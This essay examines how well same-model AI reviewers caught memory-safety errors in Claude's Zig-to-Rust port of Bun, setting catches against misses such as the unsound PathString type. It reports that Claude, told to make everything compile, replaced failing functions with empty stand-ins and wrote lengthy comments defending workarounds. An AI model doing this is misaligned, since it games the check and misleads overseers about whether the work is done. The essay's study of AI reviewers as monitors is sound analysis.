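The default-interventionist view describes the order of events in RustBrain well, but that order is a design choice, not a finding about how models reason. AkiraRust's slow mode and RustBrain's stored repairs support the view more, because the slow mode does better on complex repairs and the stored repairs supply missing knowledge. Neither result shows that a model can detect when its first answer needs reconsidering.

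The two systems provide almost no evidence about the conflict-detection view, because neither measures whether the model doubts its code before Miri runs. The temperature experiment does suggest that good repairs are sometimes among a model's less likely answers, as the view predicts for unstable errors. But the external score, not the model's own doubt, determined which repairs to abandon.

The shared-failure view explains why TestGenAgent's approval is weak evidence, especially when the same model writes the repair and decides what it should do. Neither paper compares the errors TestGenAgent misses in its own model's repairs with those it misses in another model's, so whether writing and checking errors coincide is untested.

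The outside-evidence view is the best supported. Miri's results determine whether RustBrain starts and which version it keeps, and they are AkiraRust's main evidence of whether a repair has worked. On present evidence, these systems probably rely mostly on Miri to find and reject undefined behaviour, while the models write the repairs. But Miri can't show whether a repair keeps the programmer's meaning, so both systems need another standard for that. RustBrain compares its repairs with code repaired by developers, which is a more independent check than AkiraRust's reliance on its own agent.

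## What reviewers running the same model caught and missed in Bun's Rust code

Bun is a program for running, bundling and testing JavaScript. Until May 2026 most of its code was in Zig, a language in which the programmer frees memory by hand. That month Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days, and two other Claude sessions reviewed each change. This was fresh-context review on a far larger scale than in the experiments above. But it wasn't an experiment, and nobody counted all the errors, so we don't know what share the reviewers caught.

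The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026). He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, and he chose which catches to show. A second source, *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, is a partly AI-written analysis by the GitHub user michaellady (2026). It reproduces planning documents and internal audits that the Bun team deleted just before merging the port.

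### One writer and two reviewers

For each change, one session wrote the code, two looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. According to Sumner, the reviewers saw the diff (the changed lines) but none of the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. He separated the roles because he thinks a session that has written code is biased towards getting it accepted. He doesn't report trying reviews within the session that wrote the code, so we can't tell from this case how much the separation helped.

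Besides running the same model, the reviewers relied on some of the same documents as the writer. In a trial run on three files, they checked the Rust against the Zig original and two documents that Claude had produced with Sumner's guidance. One was a porting guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and the other was a table of how long the data behind each pointer should stay valid. A mistake in either document could mislead the writer and both reviewers.

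The compiler and the test suite also provided outside checks on the port. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and 972 test files failed in the first full run. The whole suite passed by the merge on 14 May, with nearly 1.4 million assertions on one Linux system. Two reviewers had read every line before the compiler ran, but the first drafts didn't have to compile, so the compiler errors are a poor measure of how much the reviewers missed.

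### A pipe that the program would have freed twice

Sumner presents three of the "many" bugs that he says the reviewers caught, all in code that compiled and looked plausible. The one he works through closes a pipe to another process:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

Here `pipe` is a `Box`, a Rust value that owns a block of memory and frees it automatically when the variable goes out of scope. The `close` call hands the pipe to libuv, a C library for input and output. The trouble is in the timing:

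1. `close` gives libuv the pipe's address and returns at once. The closing itself happens later.
2. The block ends, so Rust frees the pipe's memory.
3. On the next turn of the program's event loop, libuv uses the old address. This is a use after free.
4. libuv then calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the same memory again. This is a double free.

The reviewer's correction was `Box::leak(pipe).close(...)`. Leaking memory is normally a fault, but here `Box::leak` only stops Rust from freeing the pipe automatically, so the callback frees it once.

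To find this bug, the reviewer had to connect the fact that libuv closes pipes asynchronously with the fact that Rust frees memory automatically at the end of the block. Zig doesn't free memory this way, so a Zig version with the same structure would not have had the bug. Finding the stale pointer in `push_and_first` requires the same kind of reasoning.

Miri probably wouldn't have helped much, since it can't check what libuv does with the pipe. The catch is therefore good evidence that a model can find a subtle memory error by reading, even in code the same model wrote. But it is one selected success, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers caught such errors.

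### A long comment as a cue for doubt

When Sumner told Claude to get every part of the program to compile, it began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also wrote suspiciously long comments explaining its workarounds. He added a rule for the reviewers that if a workaround needs a paragraph to justify it, the code is wrong and the writer must fix it. He says both problems stopped within a few hours.

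Evans and Stanovich observed that slow thinking often defends a first answer instead of testing it. Under Sumner's rule, a long defence is a reason for suspicion, so the reviewer doesn't need to judge whether the argument is good. This matters because a second session of the same model may accept the argument as easily as the first did.

The rule catches only faults that the writer justifies in a long comment. The porting guide asked for a short safety comment on every `unsafe` block, and a line such as "the caller keeps these bytes alive" would satisfy the guide without breaking the rule. A writer can also learn to omit the comment and keep the workaround. Sumner reports no counts that would rule this out.

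One of his own examples shows that review can miss a problem even when a comment warns of it. The port set the size of a storage block to 64, where the Zig code had 2,048, and a comment said the number was a stand-in until a later phase. The number stayed at 64, which cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit.

### What a narrower question found

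Before the merge, Claude agents also searched the port for violations of the rule that nothing else may change data while a mutable reference to it is in use. Bun's code often broke this rule because a method can call JavaScript that changes the same object through another pointer.

The clearest case in the documents michaellady recovered is a function called `wait_for`. It took a mutable reference to a boolean and was meant to run the event loop until the boolean became true. The compiler assumed that the event loop couldn't change the boolean, so the compiled code checked it once and then looped forever.

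The agents listed 277 suspicious functions, and reviewing agents narrowed the list to 73 by vote. The agents then examined the machine code. In 23 functions, the compiler had kept an old value and used it after the data might have changed. Another 46 broke the same rule without causing this problem in that build, and 4 were inconclusive. By michaellady's count, 22 of the 23 were fixed before the merge. The last, `handle_reading`, was not, although three similar functions in the same file were.

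If two reviewers read every line, as Sumner says, they had already let most of this code through. The model could evidently apply the rule about mutable references, because it later searched for violations once an earlier bug of the same kind had changed the question it was given. In Stanovich's account, this would be a failure of detection. It suggests that a general instruction to find faults doesn't lead the model to apply every relevant rule.

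### An error in the shared guide

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions (things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one), and Sumner says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig runs the assertion's argument in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which release builds leave out along with anything inside it, so those builds skipped the function call and live reloading broke for some web projects.

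The porting guide had prescribed that translation, giving `debug_assert!` as the Rust equivalent of Bun's assertion function without warning about arguments with side effects. A reviewer who checked the line against the guide would have found nothing wrong. This shared failure probably came from the instructions rather than the model, and a different model with the same guide might also have approved the line.

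### How `PathString` let safe code read freed memory

Within days of the merge, an issue on Bun's GitHub page reported that safe code in the port could cause undefined behaviour. The fault was in `PathString`, a type that holds a file path. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the test that exposed it. The following is a simplified reconstruction, not Bun's own code:

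```rust
pub struct PathString { addr: usize, len: usize }

impl PathString {
    pub fn init(s: &[u8]) -> Self {
        PathString { addr: s.as_ptr() as usize, len: s.len() }
    }
    pub fn slice(&self) -> &[u8] {
        unsafe { core::slice::from_raw_parts(self.addr as *const u8, self.len) }
    }
}

fn main() {
    let path = b"/tmp/a".to_vec().into_boxed_slice();
    let p = PathString::init(&path);
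    drop(path);                  // frees the bytes
    println!("{:?}", p.slice()); // reads them anyway
}
```

Rust normally tracks how long borrowed data stays valid (its lifetime). `init` borrows the path's bytes but keeps only their address and length, so the compiler no longer tracks that `p` depends on `path` and allows `drop(path)`. `slice` then builds a new reference from the old address. Its signature treats the bytes as valid for as long as `p` exists, but `drop(path)` has already freed them. Miri stopped at the line that builds the reference and reported that it had "encountered a dangling reference", according to ndiddy in *Rust codebase fails Miri checks with dangling reference UB*.

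`main` contains no `unsafe`, so the interface is unsound. If `PathString` stored an ordinary reference with a lifetime, as in `PathString<'a> { bytes: &'a [u8] }`, the compiler would reject the program.

The porting guide banned using `unsafe` to stretch a lifetime, which is in effect what `slice` does. But it also barred the first-phase translators from giving a struct a lifetime parameter for fields that hold a run of bytes, even though such a parameter is the usual way to avoid the problem. The second rule may have led to the fault, or at least made it look acceptable.

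A reviewer may also have raised the problem and been overruled. michaellady reports that in some phases the agents judging a claimed bug had to reject the claim unless they could confirm it against the Zig code. michaellady praises this rule as strict, but it lets code through whenever a bug can't be confirmed. It would work particularly badly for `PathString`, because Zig has no lifetimes to erase, so a translation could match the Zig code exactly and still be unsound in Rust. A later phase did treat undefined behaviour as a reason to block a change.

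### Does an unsound interface count as a miss?

A defender of the port can object that the test frees the path on purpose. Bun's developers write both `PathString` and its callers, and if every caller keeps the bytes alive, no user will see the fault. The issue doesn't show that Bun itself ever read freed memory this way.

That is a fair objection to calling `PathString` a crash, and the case shouldn't count as evidence of how often Bun fails. It is still a miss for a reviewer whose job was to find reasons the code might not work. Sumner chose Rust largely because its compiler rejects many uses of freed memory, and `PathString` removed that protection for every path it held.

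Unsound interfaces are also especially bad for reviewers who see only a diff, because those reviewers rely on the safe functions outside it being sound. Suppose a later change adds a caller that frees the path too early. The diff would contain only safe Rust and would compile, so the reviewer would have no reason to suspect a memory error without opening the definition of `PathString`, which isn't in the diff.

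Similar faults reached running code. In June, robobun (2026), an account that contributes to Bun, used a 20-line script to reproduce a crash in a preview of version 1.4. Several threads were reading memory that the program had given back to the operating system. It isn't clear whether `PathString` was involved.

### The audit of 13,365 `unsafe` blocks

On 21 May, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit of the port. A text search found 13,365 `unsafe` blocks. Two AI classifiers independently answered three questions about each block in a sample, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by checking the code. The first pass covered 3,531 blocks. The audit measured the four largest patterns this way and estimated the rest.

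It concludes that about 9,300 blocks, or 70%, could become safe code. It counts a block as fixed only if safe code can no longer cause undefined behaviour in a release build, so wrapping the block in a function that merely hides the danger doesn't qualify.

The audit also lists some safe functions as already wrong, each with a claimed sequence of calls that would trigger the fault. Repairing them is the first of its eight steps and, according to the audit, should not change the number of `unsafe` blocks. That number is a poor measure of soundness anyway, since `init` in the reconstruction above contains no `unsafe`.

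The adjudicator adds limited protection because it reviews only the blocks on which the two classifiers disagree. Suppose they sort 100 blocks into two groups and each gets 10 wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will both get about one block wrong, and the adjudicator will review the 18 or so that only one of them got wrong. If they get the same 10 wrong, the adjudicator will review none of them. The claimed call sequences are more useful, because anyone can turn one into a test and run it.

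### What the team has fixed since

*Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that the proposed fix for `PathString` was to mark `init` as unsafe. Each caller would then have to ensure that the bytes outlive the `PathString`. This makes the requirement explicit, but the compiler can't check that callers meet it, whereas it can check a lifetime. It is unclear whether the team merged the change.

Bun's developers started using Miri. Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), a summary of the changes on 17 May, lists a new command that runs Miri on selected parts of the code. The change that added the command also fixed an aliasing fault in a container called `HiveArray`. Another change fixed undefined behaviour in a file-reading function, which had treated a list of single bytes as a list of two-byte values, although the two need different memory layouts.

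By July, Miri was checking a growing part of the code automatically, and the team had acted on 11 rounds of security review by a Claude product. Sumner also writes that a fuzzer had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. The code still had about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`. The first stable release of the Rust version came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

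michaellady reports that an early security change addressed 36 findings but dropped three faulty automatic fixes. One had introduced a use-after-free. Another had stored a temporary view of some bytes in a field meant for data that lasts as long as the program, which is similar to the `PathString` mistake. The third didn't fix the vulnerability.

### How the four views explain the catches and misses

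On the default-interventionist view, the instruction to assume the code was wrong should have made reviewers less likely to accept a plausible draft. Their catching the closed-pipe fault fits this view. But they presumably had much the same instruction when they read `PathString`, so it can't explain why they caught one fault and missed the other. A better explanation is that the pipe fails on the code path the reviewer is reading, while `PathString` fails only with a caller the reviewer has to imagine.

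The conflict-detection view would attribute the difference to how consistently Claude makes each mistake. Claude might usually handle an asynchronous close correctly, and so have a competing answer when reviewing a faulty one, but routinely erase lifetimes when translating Zig. The audit found the same few patterns thousands of times, and the faulty YAML fix repeated a lifetime error, both of which suggest habit. But the porting guide could have caused much of that repetition, and no one measured how often Claude makes either mistake without the guide.

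The shared-failure view predicts cases like `PathString` when the same model writes and reviews, and the assertion shows how shared instructions can add to the problem. The pipe and the later hunt, in which Claude found faults that earlier Claude reviewers had missed, count against an extreme version of the view. The case has no proper comparison with a different model. CodeRabbit, another company's review tool, also commented on the port, but michaellady doesn't compare its findings with Claude's.

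There is some evidence that an AI reviewer could have caught the `PathString` fault. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that an AI scanner at Microsoft that looked specifically for memory errors found cases where purely safe code triggers undefined behaviour in Rust's standard library. Human reviewers had missed those faults for years, so some unsound interfaces are hard to spot, whoever wrote them.

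The outside-evidence view explains the miss most simply, by pointing out that the port had no Miri workflow until after the merge. Once someone wrote a short test, the verdict no longer depended on anyone's opinion of the code. But someone still had to think of freeing the path first, and 1.4 million passing assertions had not exposed the fault. The pipe is harder to explain this way because the reviewer found it without running anything.
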